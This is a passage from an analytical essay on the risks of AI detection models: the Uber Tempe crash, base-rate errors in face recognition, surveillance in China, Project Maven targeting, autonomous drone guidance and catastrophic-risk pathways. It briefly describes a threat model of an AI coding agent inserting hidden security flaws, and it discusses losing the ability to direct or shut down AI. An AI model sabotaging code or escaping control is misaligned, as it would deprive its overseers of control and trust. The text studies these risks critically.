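Applying this procedure to the Tempe crash shows a conflict between two of the unsafe actions. Uber's delay made the car less likely to brake unnecessarily but more likely to brake too late. An engineer who studies only false alarms could approve the delay without noticing that it also postpones braking in real emergencies.

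Barrett and colleagues test their method on one example, a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor online chats and flag possible bomb threats. They found the method straightforward to apply, and many of the general causes on their list were relevant to the agency. They also cite an earlier study that applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert hidden security flaws. These exercises show that the method can produce a useful list of things to check. They are weaker evidence that it finds the most important causes in practice, because the agency's system never ran and so there were no real failures to compare with the list. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with other methods, and they acknowledge that no such analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

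The detailed list of causes also suits detectors less well than the method does. It treats the AI as part of the process that people are trying to control, and covers faulty sensors only briefly. It leaves out systems where an AI is the controller, such as Uber's car. But two of the causes apply directly to people who use detectors. A person may think the AI is more capable than it is, or fail to notice that conditions have changed since its training.

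Barrett and colleagues also describe how a control system can deteriorate before anything goes wrong. A period without accidents may persuade people that a precaution is unnecessary, even if they were only lucky. Uber's test programme lost a precaution when the company removed the second operator, whatever the reason.

### Whether a malfunction is a loss of control

Chin and colleagues' definition of loss of control covers both a broken thermostat, which is a small case, and the sinking of the Titanic. They accept this, writing that loss of control in their sense has long been possible. Someone who worries about AI taking over could object that the definition makes the phrase almost useless, because engineers already have words for a malfunction, and a crash that lasts a few seconds has little in common with a permanent loss of human power.

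Official definitions are much narrower. Barrett and colleagues quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They also quote the first *International AI Safety Report*, which describes general-purpose AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Tempe crash meets neither definition, because the operator could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake, and Uber was able to change the software afterwards.

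Chin and colleagues can reply that the important questions are who lost control and at what level. Uber lost control of one car for a few seconds but kept control of its test fleet. Herzberg died and could no longer pursue any of her goals. Their definition can describe these differences, while a definition that concerns only control over the AI leaves out what happened to her. They also argue that people mostly care about control over things such as food and safety, and that control over AI is only one way to protect those things.

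The reply justifies studying malfunctions but does not answer the complaint about vocabulary. If "loss of control" covers both a faulty thermostat and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, evidence about the first can easily seem to support claims about the second. It is probably better to reserve the phrase for the active and passive forms and use the control loop to explain how ordinary malfunctions hurt people.

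The boundary with passive loss of control is still not sharp. The operator in Tempe could intervene but had stopped using that power, which is passive loss of control on a very small scale. If a whole industry relied on its detectors in the same way and could not easily go back to working without them, the narrower definitions of loss of control would begin to apply.

### Ten million scans

A detector can also report something that is not there. When the target is very rare, most alarms will be false, even from an accurate detector.

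Suppose that a system scans ten million people, of whom 10 are real targets. It detects 99 per cent of the targets and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will find 9.9 of the 10 targets on average, and it will also flag about 10,000 people by mistake. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. The general formula for the share of alarms that are real, which is the detector's precision, is:

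`precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))`

Here r is recall, the share of targets that the system finds, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the base rate, the share of scans that contain a target, which is one in a million in this example. If half of the people scanned were targets, the same system would have a precision of 99.9 per cent, so a test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets would greatly overstate its precision in use.

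Finding every target would barely help, because it would add only a tenth of a real alarm to the 10,000 false ones. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real targets found | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9.9 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 9.9 | 1 in 2 |

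For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate must be about as low as the base rate. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they keep recall at 99 per cent even if the operator raises the confidence threshold to reduce false alarms.

The usual remedy is to have a person check each alarm. Checking 10,000 alarms at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. Chin and colleagues give the example of an organisation that can handle one complaint or information request but not a thousand at once. False alarms can overwhelm reviewers in the same way, even if each one is easy to dismiss.

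Suppose the reviewers do keep up, recognise every real target, and wrongly confirm only 1 per cent of the false alarms. They will still confirm about 100 innocent people along with the 10 targets, so about nine in ten of the people they confirm will be innocent.

The rarity of real targets also makes it hard for reviewers to stay alert. They see about a thousand false alarms for every real target, so someone who rejects everything without looking will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. An operator who trusts a car too much makes the opposite mistake, but both learn from long experience with the system that checking is a waste of time. Reviewers of nuclear attack warnings face the same imbalance, with real attacks even rarer.

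### Face recognition and wrongful arrest

Live face recognition searches for rare targets. A camera films people in a street, and the software compares each face with a watchlist, a database of people the police want to find. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of such software. It distinguishes misses, where the software fails to match someone in the database, from false alarms, where it matches someone to the wrong person.

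ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC, one of the best performers, missed 0.15 per cent of people in the database at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The article's conclusion that NEC's systems correctly identified people 99.85 per cent of the time applies only to people in the database, so the figure is not the chance that a given match is correct. If the software performed equally well on 10 million passers-by, 10 of whom were on the watchlist, it would find nearly all of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Real streets would probably be harder than the test, because people do not stop and face the camera.

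Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers NIST's one-to-one test, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Iris ID's software ranked 112th among more than 350 entries in its best category. It missed 1.08 per cent of true matches with the false-match rate set at one in a million.

A search repeats the comparison for everyone in the database, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, a watchlist of 10,000 people would give about a 1 per cent chance of at least one false match for each passer-by, if the comparisons were independent. With 12 million people in the database, each search would produce about 12 false matches on average. These figures don't predict how a real product performs, because developers tune their software differently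 for large searches, but they show why good results in one-to-one comparisons are little evidence of how well software will search a large database.

The technology is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, says it came first in a NIST test with a database of 12 million people and made over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than in 2025. It does not give the error rate in the announcement. If a 40 per cent reduction applied to false alarms in the ten-million example, 6,000 would remain, and about one alarm in 600 would be real.

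Average error rates can also hide differences between groups, so NIST publishes separate rates by sex and region of birth. In an invented example, a tenth of a crowd of ten million belongs to a group with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, while the rate for everyone else is 0.1 per cent. The smaller group gets 10,000 false alarms and everyone else gets 9,000, so a tenth of the crowd receives more than half of the false alarms.

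Chin and colleagues report that inaccurate live face recognition has led to documented wrongful arrests, and that authorities have stopped using it in some cases. Such an arrest requires a failure in the officer's decision as well as in the face recognition, because the officer has to accept the false match and act on it.

The type of search affects how easily this happens. NIST considers a threshold suitable for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where false alarms must be rare and people seldom intervene. For investigations after a crime, NIST assesses the software without a threshold, so the software lists the most similar faces and a person makes the decision. If the culprit is not in the database, the list can still contain people who look like him.

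Human judgment matters most when the scores are unclear. In older tests, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a person had to decide.

A face recognition search picks out the faces that most resemble the one in the image, so an officer who compares the two photographs will naturally see a resemblance, even if the match is wrong. A witness who picks the suspect out of a set of photographs may be responding to the same resemblance. Both checks partly repeat the comparison that the software already made, so they add less evidence than they seem to.

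Evidence unrelated to appearance, such as a record of where the suspect was at the time, is more useful. It still has to be strong when false alarms are common. In the original example, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against a match being correct. Independent evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the match is right than if it is wrong would only make the odds about even.

### Unfamiliar and misleading inputs

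All these calculations assume that the error rates from testing still hold when people use the system, but they may not if the inputs are different. A detector trained on clear daytime photographs may do badly in fog, and one trained in one country may not recognise vehicles that are common in another. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is especially dangerous when monitoring does not detect the change, because people keep relying on safety procedures designed for the old conditions.

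The confidence score is not a reliable warning of error because it comes from the same learned features as the detection. A detector can give a high score to a type of object that was not in its training data. An "other" category helps only if the rest of the system handles it cautiously, and Uber's system did not.

People can also mislead a detector on purpose, for example by changing how something looks so that the detector misses it or classifies it as something else. This is a greater problem for testing than bad weather. Suppose a test correctly shows that a detector misses 1 per cent of people in ordinary photographs. Someone who finds a repeatable way to avoid detection may still be missed close to 100 per cent of the time, because the test measured random encounters rather than deliberate evasion.

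An attacker could also try to cause false alarms, since operators who receive too many may raise the threshold or stop responding. Using different kinds of sensors makes both attacks harder, because the attacker has to mislead all of them consistently. But the system also needs a safe rule for when the sensors disagree.

### What a safety argument can show

The safety standard ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, because their design or performance is inadequate for some situation or because people misuse them in foreseeable ways. Developers who follow it look for known and unknown hazardous situations and reduce the risk from them to an acceptable level. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including the data developers use to train and test it.

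A safety argument for a detector therefore begins with the conditions in which people will use it. Uber, for example, limited its tests in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but did not restrict them by lighting. Developers then have to show that the detector works well enough in those conditions and that the rest of the system can handle its failures.

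Testing alone can show less than one might expect. Suppose a detector has a miss rate of p, and testers record n independent encounters with pedestrians without a single miss. The chance of this result is (1 − p) to the power of n. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below p, the testers need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which gives:

`n ≈ 3 / p`

Developers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. The encounters must be independent, so 30 video frames of the same man on the same crossing count as roughly one. If developers retrain the detector, they cannot assume the old result applies to the new version.

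The same formula may explain why experience is a poor guide for human operators. Someone who has watched a car drive for 100 hours without a serious error can be confident only that such errors happen less often than about once every 33 hours, though the experience will probably feel like much stronger evidence.

Adding a second detector reduces the testing needed only if testers have reason to believe that the two detectors' misses are unrelated. In that case, testers need only about 300 encounters without a miss to show that each detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100, and can infer that both miss the same pedestrian less than once in 10,000 encounters. Otherwise, they need about 30,000 encounters with both detectors running and no joint miss to show directly that joint misses are that rare.

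Even a convincing test result covers only the conditions the testers sampled. Developers cannot use it to estimate the chance of a situation nobody thought to include, or to establish the most a deliberate attacker could do. It also does not show that the person watching the system will stay alert. Developers have to test that with real operators over long, uneventful shifts.

The NTSB argued that an experimental driving system will have limitations and will sometimes fail, so the danger to the public depends on having several layers of protection around it. It recommended that US regulators require companies to submit safety assessments before testing such systems on public roads, and check whether each company's plan includes adequate monitoring of the human operators.

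## How accurate detectors are used for surveillance and targeting

An accurate detector can also cause harm, because accuracy makes it more useful to a police force that wants to know who attended a protest or an army that wants to destroy a column of trucks. A perception model performs only some of the steps between taking a picture and making an arrest or carrying out an attack. How much it adds to the harm depends on which steps it performs and how hard they would be without it.

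### From a face in the crowd to an arrest

Suppose a ministry wants to find out who took part in a protest and punish them. It needs to do five things:

| Step | What a perception model contributes | What else the ministry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a person | A box around everyone in view | Cameras in the right places |
| Identify them | A comparison of each face with stored photographs | A database of faces with names |
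| Follow them across cameras | A match of face, build or clothing between views | A map of the cameras, accurate clocks, storage |
| Join the sighting to other records | Nothing | Files on addresses, jobs, travel and family |
| Act on it | Nothing | Police, courts or employers who will carry out the punishment |

A plain detector only finds a face in an image. Identifying the person requires another network, which converts the face into a list of numbers and searches a database for a similar list. Governments usually have such a database already because they issue passports and identity cards.

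The ministry could do all of this without a perception model. Secret police forces relied for decades on informers, photographs and card files, and today phone records can show who was in a square and where they went next. Cameras also cover people who left their phones at home, and they let the ministry search old footage for someone it has only now become interested in.

The model mainly saves labour. A thousand cameras record 24,000 hours of video a day. Watching all of it would take 3,000 people, each viewing one screen for an eight-hour shift. If software picks out one minute of interest in every hour, 50 people can watch the remaining 400 hours.

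Missed detections also matter less here than in a car. If each camera recognises a wanted man only half the time and he walks past five of them, the chance that at least one recognises him is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a mask that defeats one camera would probably defeat the others too. Each extra camera also adds another chance of matching the wrong man, whom the police may then arrest.

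Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union writes that most commercial surveillance cameras now include some form of video analysis, but that the older kind detects only a few types of object and often performs poorly. He expects models that combine vision with language to change this. With SAM 3, for example, an operator can search for a "man with a red umbrella" by typing that phrase.

British police run live face recognition from vans, and officers nearby stop the people it matches. The UK Home Office announced in January 2026 that it would raise the number of these vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its operations scanned about 3 million faces, produced 10 false alerts and led to 962 arrests.

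That is roughly one false alert per 300,000 faces, far fewer than the one per thousand in the invented example of ten million scans. The force that runs the vans supplied the figures, which include only the mistakes its officers discovered and leave out wanted people the system missed. Still, they suggest that a well-run system can be accurate enough that the main worry becomes who is on the watchlist, rather than false alarms. The software would work just as well if a government replaced the wanted criminals on the list with strike organisers.

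### From research papers to surveillance patents

Suppliers seldom publish what their software is based on, so it is hard to find out how much academic research ends up in such systems. Patents give a partial record because they cite earlier papers. For a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers.

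Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release, reports that the number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most of these papers.

The researchers also annotated a random sample by hand. It contained 100 papers and 100 patents, according to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covered an early version of the study. In the published results, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans. With a sample of 100, the true share of papers could plausibly be between about 83 and 94 per cent.

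The 90 per cent figure counts research that extracts certain kinds of data, whether or not it is meant for spying. The study's categories include the detection of limbs, of people shopping, and of homes, streets and offices. A pedestrian detector for emergency brakes and a program that counts customers in a queue both extract data about humans. The fivefold rise is in absolute numbers, and the whole field grew over those decades, so it does not by itself show that vision research turned towards surveillance.

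The study is also weak evidence about cause. A patent that cites a paper may rely on it heavily or hardly at all, companies patent many things they never sell, and someone else might have published the same method a year later. The study does show that work on people is an ordinary part of computer vision and that the field's vocabulary can hide this. People are the most common object in the COCO test photographs, and the researchers found that papers often refer to humans as "objects".

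*Surveillance in the CV Literature*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a narrower definition of surveillance research. It examines papers from 2015 to 2019 and counts only the development of algorithms, such as face recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups. It notes that even these algorithms often serve harmless commercial purposes, such as tagging friends in photographs. Any figure for how much of the field is surveillance research therefore depends heavily on the definition.

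### Face recognition and protest in China

Government purchases are closer to actual use than patents are. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads local authorities in China to buy face recognition, and whether unrest declines afterwards.

Researchers gathered news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 and linked these events to government procurement contracts. Among nearly 3 million contracts, they identified 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from face-recognition companies. In one, a police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

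When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, the authorities' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the authorities seem to have reacted to it.

But a third factor, such as a local economic crisis, might cause both unrest and purchases. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which such a crisis doesn't affect. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or poor visibility affect whether people also protest in a given place. When the researchers used only the part of unrest that the weather predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. This is fairly good evidence that unrest causes purchases.

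The reverse question is harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble, which can make face recognition look as if it produces protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that favours unrest leads to less of it in places that already have more face recognition. Their model is, in simplified form:

`unrest = b₁ · AI + b₂ · weather + b₃ · weather × AI + other terms`

Here "AI" is the stock of past public security contracts, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. All quantities are in standard deviations. In the baseline estimate, b₂ is 0.92 and b₃ is −0.23. With an average stock of face recognition, an increase of one standard deviation in "weather" brings 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the same increase brings 0.92 − 0.23, or 0.69, which is a quarter less.

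Cameras alone made no detectable difference, but when police bought them with face recognition, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. This suggests that recognition matters more than the sight of a camera. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the software, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. These desk officers presumably handle what the software finds, so surveillance still requires staff.

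Although the weather is as good as random, prefectures choose how much face recognition to buy. A prefecture that buys a lot might also have more informers or stricter censors, which could also weaken the effect of the weather. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. Nor did earlier unrest or the career incentives of local leaders, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. These checks make it less likely that a general difference in wealth or competence explains the result, but they can't rule out a secret programme that began at the same time.

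The estimate of "a quarter" is also less precise than it sounds. In the baseline model it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, although it is significant when the model accounts for population. The contracts show that police bought the software but do not show whether they used it to arrest organisers, visit them beforehand, or did nothing while people stayed at home out of fear.

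Beraja and colleagues' results support the claim that face recognition helps authorities who already have police, files and the power to detain people. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. The purchases also helped the suppliers. Within two years of a first contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, and it was three times as likely to begin exporting, which put part of what one government had paid for on sale to others.

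### Find, identify, track, decide, strike

An army that wants to destroy a truck follows a similar chain of steps. A drone films a road, and a detector finds the truck. A classifier or an analyst identifies it as a military model. A tracker keeps track of it as it passes under trees. Someone then decides whether to attack and, if they do, a weapon strikes the truck.

Perception models can do much of the finding and tracking, and may guide the weapon in its final approach, but they do only part of the identification. A detector can learn to tell a truck from a bus, but a truck full of shells may look just like a truck full of flour. Whether a truck is a legitimate target depends on who owns it, what it carries and who is standing next to it, and most of that information must come from intelligence reports, intercepted messages or people on the ground.

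Armies have long had more footage than their analysts could watch. The US military began Project Maven in 2017 to label drone video automatically. Google was its first technology partner, but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the resulting Maven Smart System takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Detectors mark possible targets with yellow boxes, while blue outlines show friendly forces and no-strike areas. Another program proposes a weapon for each target.

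Maven therefore covers every step up to the strike, although its detectors only draw the boxes. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, calls it the US military's primary AI operating system. At the time, US forces had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks. In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it stable, long-term funding. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

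The Maven Smart System is also used for work other than targeting, including logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Many of these users probably never choose a target.

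### How much faster, and according to whom

Most of the striking claims about Maven come from people with an interest in it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the agency that had been overseeing Maven, said at a Palantir conference in March 2026 that it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Cameron Stanley, whose office was about to take over the programme, told a Palantir audience that a task he had just demonstrated used to take hours.

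The number of Maven users is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, four times as many as two years earlier, which implies about 5,000 in early 2024. But Palantir's chief technology officer, while asking Congress for more money for Maven in 2024, said it had "tens of thousands" of users. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a user.

The 18th Airborne Corps, an army headquarters, reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If so, people spend about a hundredth as much working time on each target. Much of the time saved may have been spent copying coordinates between computers, which can be cut without harm, but the rest was spent examining targets and arguing about them.

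If the two claims described the same room, 20 people would review 1,000 recommendations an hour, which would give each person 72 seconds per recommendation, without breaks. That may be enough time to confirm that a box contains a rocket launcher in an empty field, but not to find out who lives in a house. Commanders may act on only a few recommendations and give those more time, but the published figures do not show this.

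None of these figures measures accuracy. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that Maven helped the military process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. To judge whether that was an achievement, we would need to know how many of the 1,000 the software had identified correctly, and who else died. Speed is easier to measure, and vendors can demonstrate it on stage.

### Drones that hold a target

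In Ukraine, perception models also guide weapons. Small attack drones send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Russian jamming often cuts this link, especially in the last part of the flight when the drone is close to the ground. Some drones now carry tracking software that can work without the link. After the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, the software keeps it in view and steers the drone towards it.

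In this arrangement, the pilot still finds and identifies the target and decides whether to strike, while the software takes over tracking and carries out the strike. The tracker resembles the software used to film holiday videos, but its output now steers a weapon, which makes the drone an acting system even though it doesn't select its own target. If a bus pulls in front of the targeted vehicle after the pilot's link to the drone is lost, nobody can call off the strike.

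Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies writes in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

The figures do not come from a controlled trial. Pilots may save the better drones for easier targets, and soldiers and manufacturers in Ukraine have reasons to report success because they depend on foreign money and orders. AI guidance still plausibly raises hit rates, since a drone that keeps steering after the link fails should hit more often. Buyers evidently think so too, as Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

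A perception model adds more to a jammed drone than to the ministry's search for protesters. Detection is often the inexpensive part of a process that depends on staff and files, but when jamming cuts off a drone's operator, no one else can steer it, and the model takes the operator's place. Without the model, the army might still hit the target with another drone, but it would have to pay for several more, and a moving target would often escape.

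### Whether better recognition spares civilians

The main moral argument for military recognition systems is that they could save civilian lives. In a 2018 paper to the United Nations group that discusses autonomous weapons, the US government argued that automation could help soldiers notice civilians, identify targets correctly and aim weapons more accurately. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already argued that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot.

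Accurate detectors can reduce harm in some cases. A weapon that reliably hits the right vehicle can carry a smaller charge than one that must destroy the whole street. Maven's blue outlines can remind a tired officer that a building is on the no-strike list, provided someone has added it. A drone that loses its link and falls at random endangers the people below.

The argument is weak because it considers only harm per strike, while these systems are advertised as producing more targets per hour. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a month and kills an average of one civilian for every two strikes, or 50 civilians a month. Better recognition halves the harm per strike but also lets the same staff prepare 300 strikes a month, so deaths rise to 75. Halving the harm per strike reduces total deaths only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

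A defender of these systems can answer that the extra strikes might end the war sooner, or replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. Either could be true in a particular war, but checking would require records of strikes and deaths from comparable operations with and without the software, which armies rarely release. UN expert panels have warned that AI targeting without human intervention raises ethical, legal and security risks, partly because models pick up biases from their training data. Recognition systems could plausibly reduce civilian deaths, but there is little public evidence so far that they have.

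### Whether other weapons have drawn the attention away

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that people discussing AI's dangers have mostly overlooked these uses. They write that the debate about misuse of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, has concentrated on whether the models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They call this threat hypothetical, whereas armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting.

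According to Khlaaf and colleagues, this focus shaped the rules. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and policymakers discussed limits on publishing the weights of powerful models. Almost no model had crossed the threshold then, so the order's reporting rules did not cover existing military uses. Khlaaf and colleagues add that smaller models built for one military task can perform it better than a general model.

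They think data about people is the more important ingredient. Companies train foundation models on personal information from the web and from data brokers, attackers can extract some of it from a finished model, and no known method reliably removes it. The same information helps an army or a hostile state choose whom to watch or kill. In one case they cite, someone combined a commercial face-search service with a language model to work out strangers' names and jobs. They want governments to restrict the flow of personal data, require military developers to trace where their data and labour come from, and consider keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

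Their main example of the danger is a group of Israeli systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which they say contributed to a high civilian death toll in Gaza by making error-prone predictions from personal data. They acknowledge that these are not foundation models but regard them as a precedent for how armies will use foundation models. Reuters has since reported that Maven uses Claude, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, which partly supports their view.

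The point about computing power applies even more strongly to detectors. An army can train a good vehicle detector with a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so a rule with that kind of threshold would not cover it. The point about personal data applies to face recognition, which is useless without named faces, but hardly to a tank detector, which can learn from the army's own footage.

The claim that one worry has drawn attention away from the other is less convincing. Khlaaf and colleagues do not measure how much attention either gets, and military recognition has received public attention. The protests at Google made news around the world, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The claim is more convincing if it concerns only the rules for foundation models, which mostly left out military targeting.

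Rules should cover the uses that already kill people, though someone who works on biological weapons could also argue that the worst cases deserve the most attention even if they have not happened. A single engineered disease could kill more people than a war, which is a fair reason to study pathogens as well.

### Joseph Redmon and the breast-cancer trial

Some researchers have decided not to contribute to surveillance or targeting. Joseph Redmon was YOLO's lead author, and YOLO26 keeps that detector's name and general approach. In 2018 he and Ali Farhadi ended their report on the third version, *YOLOv3: An Incremental Improvement*, by asking what people would do with such detectors now that they had them. They joked darkly about technology companies and the military, the field's two main sources of money. A footnote disclosed that Google and the US Office of Naval Research funded Redmon.

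In February 2020 Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. He said he had loved the work, but the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore".

Other researchers released a fourth version of YOLO two months later. If Redmon meant to slow the technology down, he failed, much as Palantir took Google's place after Google withdrew from Maven. But a person can refuse to take part in something without expecting to stop it, and he did not claim to be doing more. Someone with his doubts might have achieved more by staying, for example by persuading colleagues to discuss likely uses in their papers.

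The strongest argument against leaving is that the same methods do good elsewhere, such as in search and rescue. Medicine has good measurements of the benefit, and one of the best comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, reported by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. The trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

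Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 per cent. False alarms affected 1.5 per cent of women with the software and 1.4 per cent without it. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings when they used the software. Finding more cancers does not necessarily prevent more deaths, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. But this was a randomised comparison with a measured outcome, and nobody has published one for Maven.

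Redmon's choice was difficult partly because he worked on general methods. Improvements in finding small objects in large images can help both a radiologist and a drone pilot, and he could not publish them for only one of the two. Developers of finished products can more easily choose which uses to support. The weights of the Swedish software, trained on mammograms, would not help the ministry that wants to identify protesters, and a company can sell a tumour detector while refusing to build a face-recognition system for the police.

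## Whether detection models could contribute to a global catastrophe

The crashes, arrests and air strikes described so far fall short of a global catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Existential risks are the most severe in this category. A detector could contribute to such harm only through what people and machines do with its output, so each route has several steps, most of which do not involve the detector.

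### Catastrophe without an AI agent

Carlsmith's power-seeking argument assumes a system that is powerful, makes plans and understands what it would gain from power. A model without goals could also lead to a catastrophe if it gave a new ability to presidents, generals or terrorists, who already make plans and seek power. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, is a small example. The worm had no goals, but the people who built it chose the target and planned the attack.

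People and their tools do make plans when taken together, so this claim only moves the agency from the machine to its users. That still matters in practice, because a government can deter, bribe or arrest the users. The concern can also fairly be described as the old worry about dual use. The usual reply is that advanced AI is good at many tasks at once and easy to copy, but only the second is true of a detector.

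A detection model can contribute to a catastrophe without having goals, but only if it provides something important that its users don't already have. For example, a state that wants to destroy an enemy's cities doesn't need a model to find them, because their locations are already known.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh describes this mainly in terms of superintelligent systems, but adds that the same would apply to a narrow system with extreme capabilities. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock leads to permanent collapse.

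To illustrate accumulation, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2035. Fake videos sway elections, criminals break into household devices, governments of all kinds watch their citizens, and people stop trusting institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents and triggers a collapse. Perception models would contribute a lot to the surveillance in this scenario but little to the cyberattack.

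A detector would count as a cause of a decisive catastrophe, rather than one input among many, if the event would have been much less likely without it. For an accumulative catastrophe, detectors would have to do lasting damage to something society needs in order to recover, and do it faster than people repaired it. Other technology would also have to be unable to do nearly the same damage.

Kasirzadeh compares this accumulation of harms to climate change, in which each emission is minor. But scientists can measure carbon dioxide and estimate the effect of each tonne, and nobody has a comparable measure of a society's resilience. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies and calls for models that researchers could check against history. The accumulative hypothesis is plausible but hard to test for now, and almost any harmful technology could count as a contributor.

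### Nuclear weapons that hide

Nuclear deterrence depends on the fear of retaliation. A state that destroys most of a rival's nuclear weapons but misses a few may lose several of its own cities. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making it easier to carry out a disarming strike, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate.

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many. Lieber and Press's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, published by the Belfer Center, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent in 2017. At the 2017 rate, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact on average. Firing two at each would leave about 2, if the misses were independent.

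This improvement came from better guidance. Detectors contributed little, since silos do not move. Detection matters for weapons that do, mainly submarines and missiles on trucks. In the Gulf War of 1991, the US-led coalition struggled greatly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think better radar satellites, drones and data processing have made hiding harder since then, although they still call the search a major challenge.

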